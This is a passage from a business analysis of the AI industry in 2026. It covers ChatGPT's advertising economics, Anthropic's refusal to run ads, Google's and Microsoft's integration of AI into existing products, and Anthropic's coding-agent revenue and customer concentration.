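| 900 million | 50 million at $20 | $1.0bn | $1.18 |
| 1.2 billion | 50 million at $20 | $1.0bn | $0.87 |
| 1.2 billion | 67 million at $20 | $1.33bn | $1.18 |
| 1.2 billion | 50 million, half at $20 and half at $8 | $0.7bn | $0.61 |

A larger audience does not by itself raise subscription revenue per free user, which stays at $1.18 as long as one user in 18 pays. Cheaper plans lower that figure unless they attract enough people who would otherwise have paid nothing.

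PYMNTS cites a projection that OpenAI's inference will cost $14.1 billion in 2026, or $1.175 billion a month. This covers everyone OpenAI serves, including companies that use the API. If free users account for half of it and consumer subscribers for a quarter, a free user costs about 51 cents a month. The subscribers in the last row of the table bring in $700 million a month and cost $294 million to serve, which leaves about 35 cents per free user. Advertising would have to cover the other 16 cents, or $2.2 billion a year.

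ChatGPT's advertising had an annualised revenue of about $2 billion before the 2026 holiday season, or 14 to 15 cents per free user a month. On these assumptions, it nearly closes the gap. But if free users cost twice as much, advertising must bring in about $9.2 billion a year. If every subscriber pays $20, subscriptions cover the whole consumer bill without advertising. Axios reported in March that OpenAI was losing money on consumers, which suggests that subscribers pay well below $20 on average, that free users cost more than 51 cents, or both.

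All of this concerns only the cost of answering questions. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year is $0.75 billion a quarter, compared with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising would have to become many times larger to make a significant difference to the company's overall finances.

OpenAI plans for that. According to investingLive (2026), its advertising chief, David Dugan, gave a target of $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, roughly half of what Meta now earns from advertising. With today's audience, that would be about $7 a month for each free user, about fifty times the mid-November level.

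Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, compared the plan with the two most successful precedents. He estimated in September that ChatGPT would earn $500 million in its first full year of advertising. Adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in its first year with AdWords, its system for selling search advertisements, and Facebook earned $80 million in its first year of advertising in its news feed. Battelle's estimate now looks low. If growth was fairly steady between the published figures and advertising revenue stays at an annual rate of $2 billion until February, ChatGPT will earn about $1 billion in the first year, far more than Google or Facebook did but less than the $2.5 billion OpenAI had promised.

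Battelle also calculated that if OpenAI matched Google's growth for five years, it would still fall $67 billion short of its $100 billion. Google had an easier task because companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets online in 2001, so it could grow as budgets moved from newspapers and television. Online advertising now takes more than 70% of spending. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple together hold 63% of the online market, and OpenAI has to take most of its growth from them.

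### Video, a browser, devices and the turn to business customers

OpenAI also invested in other consumer products during 2025. It bought a hardware start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive to build AI devices. It also launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, and Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in.

Google's progress led OpenAI to issue a "code red" directive on 2 December 2025, two weeks after the release of Gemini 3, that turned the whole company's resources to improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. Gemini was still much smaller, with about 60 million daily users of its phone app that month, 16% of ChatGPT's total. But the three Gemini launches that Cohen and colleagues tracked had together raised its market share by nearly three percentage points, while OpenAI's launches were followed by less user growth than before. ChatGPT's daily users grew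 26% in the month after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and 5% in the month after it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering a move away from video, browsers and devices and towards business customers, according to Axios. On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex, web browsing and other agents. The browser therefore remained in the company's plans as part of a larger product, but the announcement did not mention video or devices.

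Advertising continued after the change and grew. The status of shopping is less clear. In March, OpenAI still listed commerce among the areas it had expanded into, but in August it listed its sources of income as advertising, subscriptions, sales to companies and the API, without mentioning commissions on purchases.

Business customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March, and the company expected them to reach half by the end of the year. They had passed half by mid-August, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra also reports that OpenAI's total revenue run rate had grown 35% since the start of July, and its business run rate 50%. If business customers made up half of the total by then, consumer revenue had grown by about 23% in those six or seven weeks.

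### Anthropic's refusal to carry advertising

Anthropic also has free and paid versions of its consumer app, but chose not to put advertising in it. It explained the decision in *Claude is a space to think*, published in early February 2026, days before OpenAI began testing ads. Its Super Bowl commercials that month mocked chatbots that slip sales pitches into personal advice.

Anthropic's written case against advertising rests on incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers has reason only to look for the cause, such as stress or a noisy bedroom, while one that carries advertising also has a reason to look for something the user might buy. Even if ads stay outside the answers, Anthropic argues, they reward the company for keeping people in the app longer, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic also says that people tell chatbots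 more than they would type into a search engine, and that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it.

OpenAI's principles address most of these points by promising that advertisements do not affect answers, that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it will always offer a version without advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether such promises will hold under commercial pressure. The early record partly supports Anthropic on the spread of advertising. OpenAI's January post described matching advertisements to the current conversation, though it also mentioned a setting to turn personalisation off. The February test used past chats as well, and by August advertisers could target audiences they defined themselves. There is no comparable evidence that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers.

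Refusing ads also cost Anthropic little. Claude's phone app had about 2.5 million daily users in December 2025, which implies roughly 13 million monthly users. At the rate ChatGPT earned per free user in November 2026, advertising to all of them would have brought in a little over $20 million a year, less than half a percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The refusal will cost more if Claude's audience grows. Anthropic has left open the option of reversing it and has promised to explain its reasons if it does.

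What Claude's app does have is users who pay. Cohen and colleagues compared the three apps with estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower for December 2025:

| App | Daily users | Revenue per daily user, per year | Revenue per monthly user, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 390 million | about $9 | about $3.80 |
| Gemini | over 60 million | about $0.60 | about $0.11 |
| Claude | about 2.5 million | about $28 | about $5.40 |

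The last column is calculated from the study's figures for daily revenue and daily use. The widely repeated finding that Claude earns three times as much per user as ChatGPT is based on daily users. Claude's users open the app less often, so a daily count leaves out more of them. Per monthly user, Claude's advantage over ChatGPT falls to about 40%. Its advantage over Gemini is very large on either measure, but Google earns most of its money from Gemini through other products.

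These estimates cover only payments through the Apple and Google app stores. They total about $280 million a month for ChatGPT, far below the $1 billion that 50 million subscribers would pay at $20 each. Many subscribers evidently pay on the website or pay less than $20. Claude's users are also concentrated in rich countries, where people pay more for apps in general.

### Was it a mistake to put consumers first?

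The technology and finance writer Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI made a basic error when it put consumers ahead of companies. Pejic's case leans on market shares and on Google's strengths. Written out in full, with the steps it takes for granted, the argument runs:

1. OpenAI gave consumers priority over companies.
2. Companies are better customers, because they pay for what they use and most consumers pay nothing.
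3. OpenAI's attention to consumers cost it business customers, who went to Anthropic.
4. OpenAI cannot count on its lead among consumers, because Google can reach the same people through its search engine and phones.
5. OpenAI would therefore have done better to put companies first.

OpenAI gave consumers priority, but it also sold to businesses. It had offered an API since 2020 and had more than nine million paying business users by February 2026. Its most visible new products in 2025, however, were for consumers, and the December directive also focused on consumers.

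There is strong evidence that companies are better customers than consumers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with a consumer audience less than a hundredth the size of OpenAI's. But a consumer audience can be worth more to a company than what it pays. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, it put its user numbers near the start of the announcement, and investors' money has paid for much of its research. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have had better customers but raised far less money.

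The weakest part of this argument is the claim that consumers distracted OpenAI from business customers. The timing fits, since OpenAI lost its lead among first-time business buyers between December 2025 and March 2026, while it was concentrating on ChatGPT. When it turned back to business customers, its business run rate doubled in the third quarter of 2026, the company told Forlini. But Claude Code was also becoming popular with programmers during the months when OpenAI lost its lead. OpenAI could have lost those customers even without a chatbot to distract it, if its coding tool was worse.

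OpenAI's main reply is that its scale among consumers helps it sell to companies, because people who use ChatGPT at home ask for it at work. This is plausible for office subscriptions, which staff choose partly by familiarity, but less so for the API and coding agents, where buyers compare tools on results. Familiarity clearly did not prevent the fall in first-time purchases, which happened while ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. By late September 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks, together had 35 million weekly users, about 3% as many as ChatGPT.

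Google is a serious threat to ChatGPT's consumer lead, but that lead was still very large. It shrank by about ten percentage points in the two and a half years to December 2025, a slower decline than Pejic's description of it as "shrinking dramatically" suggests. In March 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's monthly web visits and mobile sessions at six times those of the next largest AI app, and ChatGPT added some 200 million users between July and September.

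Another reply is that it is too early to judge, because OpenAI only began to earn money from free users in February 2026. Its advertising is growing faster than Google's or Facebook's did at the same age. Even modest advertising may come close to covering what free users cost, which weakens the claim that they are a permanent burden. This does not show that revenue from free users will ever fund frontier research, because that depends on meeting a target that would require much faster growth than Google's. The reply also leaves open why OpenAI waited more than three years to start.

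OpenAI's slow sales may instead be due to the quality of its models. The Wall Street Journal attributed the flat run rate of autumn 2026 partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, according to Forlini. One early tester praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer but recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. A disappointing model hurts sales to both consumers and companies, so the flat autumn is weak evidence of which group OpenAI should have put first. But GPT-6.2 was not the reason Anthropic moved ahead, because Anthropic's revenue had already passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, before the model came out.

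The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than Pejic's. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an audience, a brand and access to capital that no competitor could match. OpenAI hurt itself by waiting until 2026 to earn money from most of that audience, and by letting Anthropic establish itself among programmers in the meantime.

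## Ecosystem integration: AI inside products people already use

Google could reach consumers without first persuading them to try a new product. Its search engine, email service and phones already had billions of users, and from 2023 it added AI models to these products. People come across an integrated feature while doing something else, but they need a reason to open a standalone app such as ChatGPT. Google offers both an integrated AI summary above its search results and a standalone chatbot app, Gemini.

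### Integration, bundling and the cost of an audience

A feature can be integrated into a product without being bundled into its price, and Google's office suite, Workspace, first offered AI this way. In August 2023 Google began selling an add-on assistant that could draft emails in Gmail and summarise documents in Docs. On 15 January 2025 it included the assistant in the ordinary business plans and raised their prices. Companies on the Business Standard plan had paid $12 a month per employee, or $32 with the add-on. The new price was $14 with the assistant included.

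Whether Google gained from this change depends on how many people already had the add-on, which Google has not published. If ten in every 100 did, Google received $1,400 a month from those 100 people both before the change ($1,200 for the plan and $200 for the add-on) and after it. Google's revenue therefore rose if fewer than one in ten had bought the add-on, but it also had to pay for AI answers for everyone who hadn't.

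A company with an existing audience pays less to reach each user of a new feature. Suppose a new app spends $3 on advertising for every person who installs it, and one in four still uses it a month later. Each lasting user then costs $12, and 100 million would cost $1.2 billion. Google can reach that many people by adding a button to a page they already open. ChatGPT also avoided most of this cost because its early users came through press coverage and word of mouth. Few products spread that way.

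In 2021, Google paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile networks $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default, according to evidence in the US search monopoly case. An AI feature in Search therefore reaches an audience that Google has already paid for. Google still has to pay for inference, which can be expensive because an integrated feature also answers people who never asked for AI.

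Alphabet does not report income from bundled AI separately, and the revenue that AI helps it keep is even harder to identify. If a good AI answer stops someone from moving to ChatGPT, Google keeps the advertising revenue from that person's searches, but the accounts don't distinguish it from other search revenue.

### Google's steps from 2023 to 2026

Google began by merging its two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, on 20 April 2023. They had been developing separate models, and Google wanted them to pool their staff and computing. DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, led the new laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its main project was Gemini, a family of models that Google released on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. The largest was for difficult tasks, the middle one was for products with many users, and the smallest could run on a phone without a data centre. The range of sizes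 suited integration, because a search engine needs fast, cheap answers and a phone has little memory.

In February 2024 Google renamed its chatbot, Bard, as Gemini and gave it an Android app. Android users could also let Gemini replace Google Assistant, the older voice assistant on their phones. Google announced in March 2025 that it would move most phones to Gemini by the end of that year, but later extended the timeline into 2026. Google sold the first paid version of the standalone Gemini app for $20 a month, bundled with two terabytes of online storage. Since May 2025 it has sold a $20 plan called AI Pro and a $250 plan called AI Ultra.

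Google changed Search more slowly. It tested AI answers with volunteers from May 2023, and a year later it launched AI Overviews, short summaries above the usual links, in the United States. AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation, followed for all American users in May 2025. It breaks a question into several searches, runs them at the same time and writes one answer from the results.

Google has been cautious about making AI Mode the standard form of search. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, posted in September 2025 that AI Mode would become the default, then said two days later that he had not meant it would replace the main search page. Google instead made AI Mode easier to reach. In December 2025 it began testing a way for phone users to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode, and by July 2026 it had combined the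 two into what chief executive Sundar Pichai called "one seamless Search experience".

As the audience grew, Google reduced what it offered for free. On 9 October 2026 it limited free users of the Gemini app to Flash-Lite, the app's lightest model. Four days later it released the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon to consumers, but only on paid plans.

### Gemini's reach

The Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Pichai announced that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Many people use both, so the two numbers cannot be added together.

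These are monthly counts, and OpenAI reports weekly ones, so they do not show that Gemini has caught up with ChatGPT. Alphabet's third-quarter results gave no daily figure for the app, though Pichai had said in July that its daily users had tripled in a year. The research firm Comscore estimated use by counting the questions and requests that a panel of Americans typed into seven assistants. Between January and June 2026, Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30% and ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish the size of its panel, but changes this large are unlikely to be noise alone.

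Alphabet's revenue was $127.58 billion in the third quarter, 25% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search and related advertising brought in $63.35 billion, and Google Cloud, which includes Workspace, brought in $30.71 billion. Alphabet did not report how many people pay for its AI plans or how much the Gemini app earns. Pichai said that in Search, the company builds the experience first, "followed by monetization".

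Pichai said in July that nearly 90 of the 100 largest American companies used Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for office staff and company data. That count may include small trials.

### The threat to search advertising

Google mostly earns money from a search when someone clicks an advertisement, so its search revenue is roughly the number of searches times the average number of paid clicks per search times the average price per click. Someone searching for running shoes on an ordinary results page may click two shops' advertisements to compare prices. If an AI answer recommends a shoe and explains why, the same person may click once or not at all.

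AI answers also cost more to produce. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. The gap has narrowed since. Pichai said in October 2024 that Google had cut the computing cost of its AI search answers by more than 90% in 18 months. In July 2026 he said an AI Mode answer cost less than at any time since launch.

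Google's search revenue kept rising after AI answers arrived, from $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that growth reached 19% that quarter.

| Period | Growth in search revenue on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% |
| 2024 | 13% |
| 2025 | 13% |
| January–March 2026 | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | 17% |
| July–September 2026 | 12% |

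The slowdown in the third quarter alarmed investors. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed it to AI Mode's lower earnings per query, currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). He did not say how much less AI Mode earns. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since trading began in 2004. One fund manager told Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, that investors needed to see search growth speed up "in a market worried about AI cannibalizing the franchise". Profit had also missed forecasts, and losses on investments explained only part of the shortfall, so AI Mode was not the only reason the shares fell.

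The slowdown looks smaller over two years, because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually strong. Search revenue was about 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier, and about 28% higher in the third. But it stayed at about $63.3 billion between those two quarters of 2026, whereas it had grown by 4% between the same quarters of 2025.

Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue, according to Alphabet's filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Paid clicks had grown 11% over the first nine months of the year, which implies growth of between 12% and 13% in the first half. Growth in clicks therefore slowed while, by Pichai's account, the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. One would expect this if AI Mode were adding searches that earn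 little.

Schindler's defence is that most AI Mode queries are additional, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. Suppose an ordinary search earns 10 cents on average and 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are additional. The other 40 replace ordinary searches that would have earned $4 in total, so AI Mode has to earn 4 cents per query to keep revenue the same. In general, revenue rises if AI Mode's earnings per query, as a share of an ordinary search's, exceed the share of its queries that replace ordinary searches. If most queries are additional, AI Mode can therefore earn half as much per query as ordinary search and still increase revenue.

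That calculation leaves out computing costs, which raise the level AI Mode has to reach. It also treats all searches as equally valuable. If the searches that AI Mode replaces are mostly about hotels and insurance, and the additional ones are mostly about homework, Google loses more than an estimate based on averages would show. But some people would have taken their question to ChatGPT if Google had offered only links, and Google loses no revenue by answering those searches in AI Mode.

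Outside studies support the view that AI answers reduce clicks. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one, and clicked a link inside the summary on only 1%. These figures show a correlation, and some of the difference would exist without AI because Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which a few words may answer completely. Pew's comparison also concerns unpaid links, so the lost clicks mainly affect publishers.

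The marketing agency Seer Interactive also studied advertisements, following about 3,100 informational searches for 42 organisations between June 2024 and September 2025. On searches that showed an AI Overview, the share of people who clicked an advertisement fell from about 20% to about 6% over that period. Alphabet's accounts show no comparable fall, but informational searches attract few advertisers, and Google earns most from searches by people who want to buy. Schindler said in 2025 that AI Overviews earned about as much per search as ordinary results. Clicks could have fallen without reducing revenue if AI answers mostly replaced clicks that were worth little to Google.

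AI Mode is a test of that explanation, because it can handle a whole purchase, from the first question to the choice of a shop. Google expanded advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries in the week it reported its results. Rumours that Google was retreating from AI Mode were based on one user's report that the button had disappeared from his browser, though he could still use AI Mode in other sessions.

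### Gemini models inside Apple's Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to bring Google's technology to the iPhone. Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini and use them to run a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, according to the companies' joint statement (Google, 2026). The companies did not publish the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

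Apple released the new assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, though not in the European Union or China (Rijo, 2026, *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China*). Apple added more languages on 26 October. It limits how many requests each person can send to its servers in a day and plans to sell a larger allowance.

Siri AI uses Gemini technology but is not the Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). According to Charlton (2026), in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, Apple and Google developed the models together, and Apple runs them on its devices and through its own private cloud system. If someone asks Siri for a good restaurant nearby, Apple controls the conversation and decides what appears on the screen. Google earns a fee but gains neither a user for its own app nor a place to advertise.

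A billion dollars is about 0.2% of Alphabet's annual revenue at its current rate, and far less than the roughly $20 billion Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, a figure disclosed in the monopoly case. Some questions that Siri AI answers would once have been Google searches, with advertisements, so Google is supplying technology that could reduce its own search revenue on iPhones. It had good reason to do so, because Apple could have bought a model elsewhere, and Google would then have lost both the searches and the fee.

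The agreement does not give Google sole access to Apple's customers. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes tools that let app developers use Claude, Gemini or any other cloud model whose provider follows Apple's technical standard.

### The search monopoly remedies

US courts have limited the contracts Google can use to distribute Gemini. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department then asked him to force Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. It also wanted the remedies to cover AI products, because Google could use the same kind of contract to protect Gemini from ChatGPT. Evidence at the hearing in April 2025 showed that Google had begun paying Samsung to install Gemini on its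 phones.

In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for distribution, partly because he thought chatbots had already given Google the competition that the search market had lacked. But he banned exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. In December 2025, he limited default agreements to one year.

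Under these terms, Google can pay Samsung to put Gemini on a new phone, but cannot require Samsung to leave out ChatGPT. Google also cannot require Samsung to install Gemini in exchange for access to Google's app store, which a phone maker can hardly do without. Each year Samsung can ask OpenAI or another competitor for a better offer. Google still has an advantage, because it can pay from its search profits while OpenAI is making large losses.

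The ban covers contracts with other companies, so Google can still put Gemini into its own search engine, email and browser, which make up the largest part of its distribution. The Apple agreement also falls largely outside the ban's main target, since Apple licenses technology for its own assistant and does not distribute the Gemini app. Google appealed in January 2026 and the Justice Department in February, so a higher court can still loosen or tighten the terms.

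### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft tried integration before Google did, using OpenAI's models. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, which ran on GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI released that model to ChatGPT's subscribers. Microsoft could promote the chatbot through Windows and its Edge browser, but people who had Bing on their computers were not in the habit of searching with it. The web-traffic firm StatCounter estimates that Bing's share of the world search market rose only from about 3% to about 4% over the next two years.

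Microsoft also had office software that people already used habitually. In November 2023 it put Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, on general sale to large companies for $30 per user per month. Copilot can, for example, summarise a Teams meeting and use the notes to draft an email in Outlook, without anyone copying text between programs. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot users, about 3% of the more than 450 million people whose employers paid for its office suite.

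That share is low, but 15 million users at $30 a month would pay $5.4 billion a year before discounts. If Microsoft had instead followed Google's approach to Workspace, giving Copilot to all 450 million users and raising the price by $2 a month, it would have collected $10.8 billion a year but had to serve thirty times as many people. An add-on limits serving costs to the users who value the feature most, while a bundle is more profitable only if many of the people who receive it rarely use it.

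Copilot also competed with ChatGPT inside the same companies. The drug maker Amgen bought Copilot for 20,000 employees in 2024, and a year later many of them had moved to ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported in June 2025. Employees already knew ChatGPT from home. Amgen is only one company, but its experience shows that people will leave an integrated assistant for a separate one when both use models from the same developer.

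### Other companies' apps inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has tried to make ChatGPT a distribution channel for other companies' products. Its first attempt, in March 2023, was a set of plugins that let ChatGPT search for flights or order groceries. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in the spring of 2024. According to a software founder who met him in May 2023, Altman said that many companies had thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

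The second attempt, a store for customised chatbots, opened in January 2024. The third began in October 2025 with apps from companies including Spotify, Canva, Expedia and Zillow. These apps do more than the plugins did. A user who asks for flats in Pittsburgh can get Zillow's map inside the conversation, move around it, and ask ChatGPT which flats are close to a park. Since December 2025, any developer has been able to submit an app for review.

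ChatGPT gives a company like Expedia access to hundreds of millions of people. But customers may come to think of ChatGPT as the place to book hotels, and OpenAI could later charge for a good position or favour a competitor. Website owners already have this problem with Google. Large companies with their own audiences have the most to lose, and in 2025 Amazon blocked OpenAI's software from reading its shop pages. Smaller companies have more reason to join, but they bring fewer customers to make the platform worth using.

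### When distribution beats a separate product

Microsoft's experience is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether distribution, combined with an equal or better model, can overcome an established habit. Bing and ChatGPT both used OpenAI models, Bing had the newer one first, and Microsoft had a far larger existing audience, but ChatGPT still won the consumer market.

Google's AI Mode reached a billion monthly users in little more than a year because people were already used to asking Google questions and did not have to choose a new supplier. The effect of distribution on the Gemini app is harder to interpret. Android users could install the app from February 2024, but its clearest gains on ChatGPT came later, after the release of stronger models. Distribution seems to have increased the effect of a good model without making up for a weaker one.

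An integrated assistant's advantage also depends on the task. The advantage is greater when the product already contains the necessary information, such as a long email thread that someone wants summarised, than when people start with an empty page or compare several tools on the quality of their results, as programmers often do.

Distribution first benefits the company that owns the product, which can change its AI supplier. Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT in December 2024 and later chose Gemini as the basis for its own models. Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in September 2025, after the assistant had depended on OpenAI for more than two years. Google avoids the risk of being replaced in Search, Workspace and Android because it owns both the products and the models, but Apple could replace it as a supplier for Siri.

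## Developer tools and sales to companies

Programming was the first kind of office work for which companies spent heavily on AI models, and Anthropic gained the most from that spending. By the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI was winning large customers from Anthropic with better models and lower prices.

### Why programming came first

Computers can check much of a programmer's work by running tests, small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. A coding agent can change code, run the tests, read the error message and try again until the tests pass, without anyone reading the failed attempts. A lawyer who asks a model for a contract clause, by contrast, has to read every version. Tests also help in training, because AI developers can have a model attempt thousands of programming problems and automatically reward the solutions that work. Code that passes its tests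 can be insecure or hard to maintain, so companies still need people to review it.

Programmers are also expensive. A programmer who costs an employer $200,000 a year, including benefits, costs about $100 an hour, so a tool that saves four hours a month is worth about $400 a month.

Lorica (2026) also points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that companies may want more software when it becomes cheaper. But an insurer that processes claims faster does not receive more claims. Lorica is therefore cautious about using programmers' demand to predict what other office workers will spend.

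### A monthly seat and a metered agent

A coding agent uses far more tokens than a chat, mainly because its software has to send the model the instructions, the relevant code and the results so far at every step, because the model keeps no memory between them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

At those prices, if an office worker asks a 500-token question and gets a 400-token answer, the exchange costs one cent. If a programmer tells an agent to fix a bug, the agent might take 40 steps, with the model reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500 at each one. The total of two million tokens read and 20,000 written would cost $8.40 at full price. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently read. If 90% of the tokens read are billed at a tenth of the usual price, fixing the bug costs $1.92.

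Anthropic sells a Team seat for a fixed $25 a month, and an Enterprise seat for $20 a month plus metered use. On the assumptions above, the bills would be:

| Employee | Use in a month | Tokens | Fixed seat | Seat plus metered use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker with a chatbot | 400 questions | 0.36 million | $25 | $24 |
| Programmer with one agent | 200 tasks | 404 million | $25 | $404 |
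| Programmer with three agents | 600 tasks | 1.2 billion | $25 | $1,172 |

The office worker costs the employer about the same either way. The programmers would reach the fixed seat's usage limit long before the end of the month, because Anthropic could not afford to serve them for $25. Anthropic has told a business partner that its gross margin on existing models is about 75%, according to Parekh, so $384 of tokens would cost it roughly $96 to provide. The $404 bill is worth paying for the employer if the agent saves the programmer more than about four hours a month.

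Anthropic also sells individuals plans with higher limits for $100 or $200 a month. Parekh reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tested both companies' $200 plans and found that Anthropic's provides about five times as much use as OpenAI's, with each company's tokens valued at its own API prices. That method favors a company with higher API prices, so the difference in finished work may be smaller.

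Even generous usage limits have led to disputes with customers. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate plans. In November a US judge dismissed some claims but let key ones go ahead in a lawsuit over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

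### From supplier to Claude Code and Cowork

Many programmers first used Claude inside other companies' products. Users could choose it in Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, and in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which began offering it in 2024. Anthropic earned money from the tokens these products used, while Cursor and GitHub set the price programmers paid and decided which other models to offer.

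In February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of its own agent, Claude Code. Programmers typed an instruction into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, and the agent read the project, edited files and ran the tests. The full release followed in May. By September, Claude Code's annualised revenue was over $500 million, according to Anthropic (2025), and it reached $1 billion within six months of the full release. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic put the figure at over $2.5 billion, more than double what it had been at the start of the year, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

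Anthropic's total revenue run rate rose from just over $5 billion in August 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, and Claude Code's share of it rose from about a tenth to about 18%. Most of the company's revenue still came from elsewhere, including selling models to companies that made competing agents.

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, does similar work for people who don't program. It can open files, move between applications and carry out tasks with many steps, such as collecting figures from several spreadsheets and writing a report. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Cowork's early adoption as faster than Claude Code's at the same stage. This is weak evidence of stronger demand, because Anthropic had many more customers to offer Cowork to in 2026 than it had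 when it launched Claude Code a year earlier. In September, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chat app.

Companies still spend much less on AI for office workers than for programmers. Rijo reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code. Anthropic is trying to expand this market with the help of consulting firms. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC includes it in projects for clients.

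### What large customers spend

The two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece. According to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, some investors had guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The guess is plausible, since both resold Claude to large numbers of programmers, but it has not been confirmed. In mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $4 billion, the top two customers contributed about $1.2 billion of it.

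Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together provided about 25%. The five largest provided 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half if they were the same five customers throughout.

A small group of companies still pays most of the bill:

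| Customers, October 2025 to September 2026 | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | about 11,900 | $26.1bn | $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | about $9.2bn | $230 |

More than 1,900 of the larger customers paid at least $1 million, up from just over 1,000 three months earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

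The prospectus puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who have left as zero. At 900%, a group that paid $1 million a year ago now pays $9 million. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140% in June, with an upper limit of 170%. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. If the two figures cover similar periods, about 70% of its revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier, and the rest came from new ones.

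Retention compares customers' spending with what they spent a year earlier, so it can be high even if they have recently cut back. Suppose a company spent $10,000 a month on Claude in October 2025, $100,000 in May 2026 and $35,000 in October 2026. Its retention is 350%, even though it has cut its spending by almost two thirds since May. Lorica adds that many customers started by spending very little, which makes large percentages easy to reach.

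Contracts offer Anthropic little protection against such cuts. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of purchases that Anthropic had not yet booked as revenue. It had booked $17 billion in the previous three months, so the commitments covered about ten weeks of sales at that rate.

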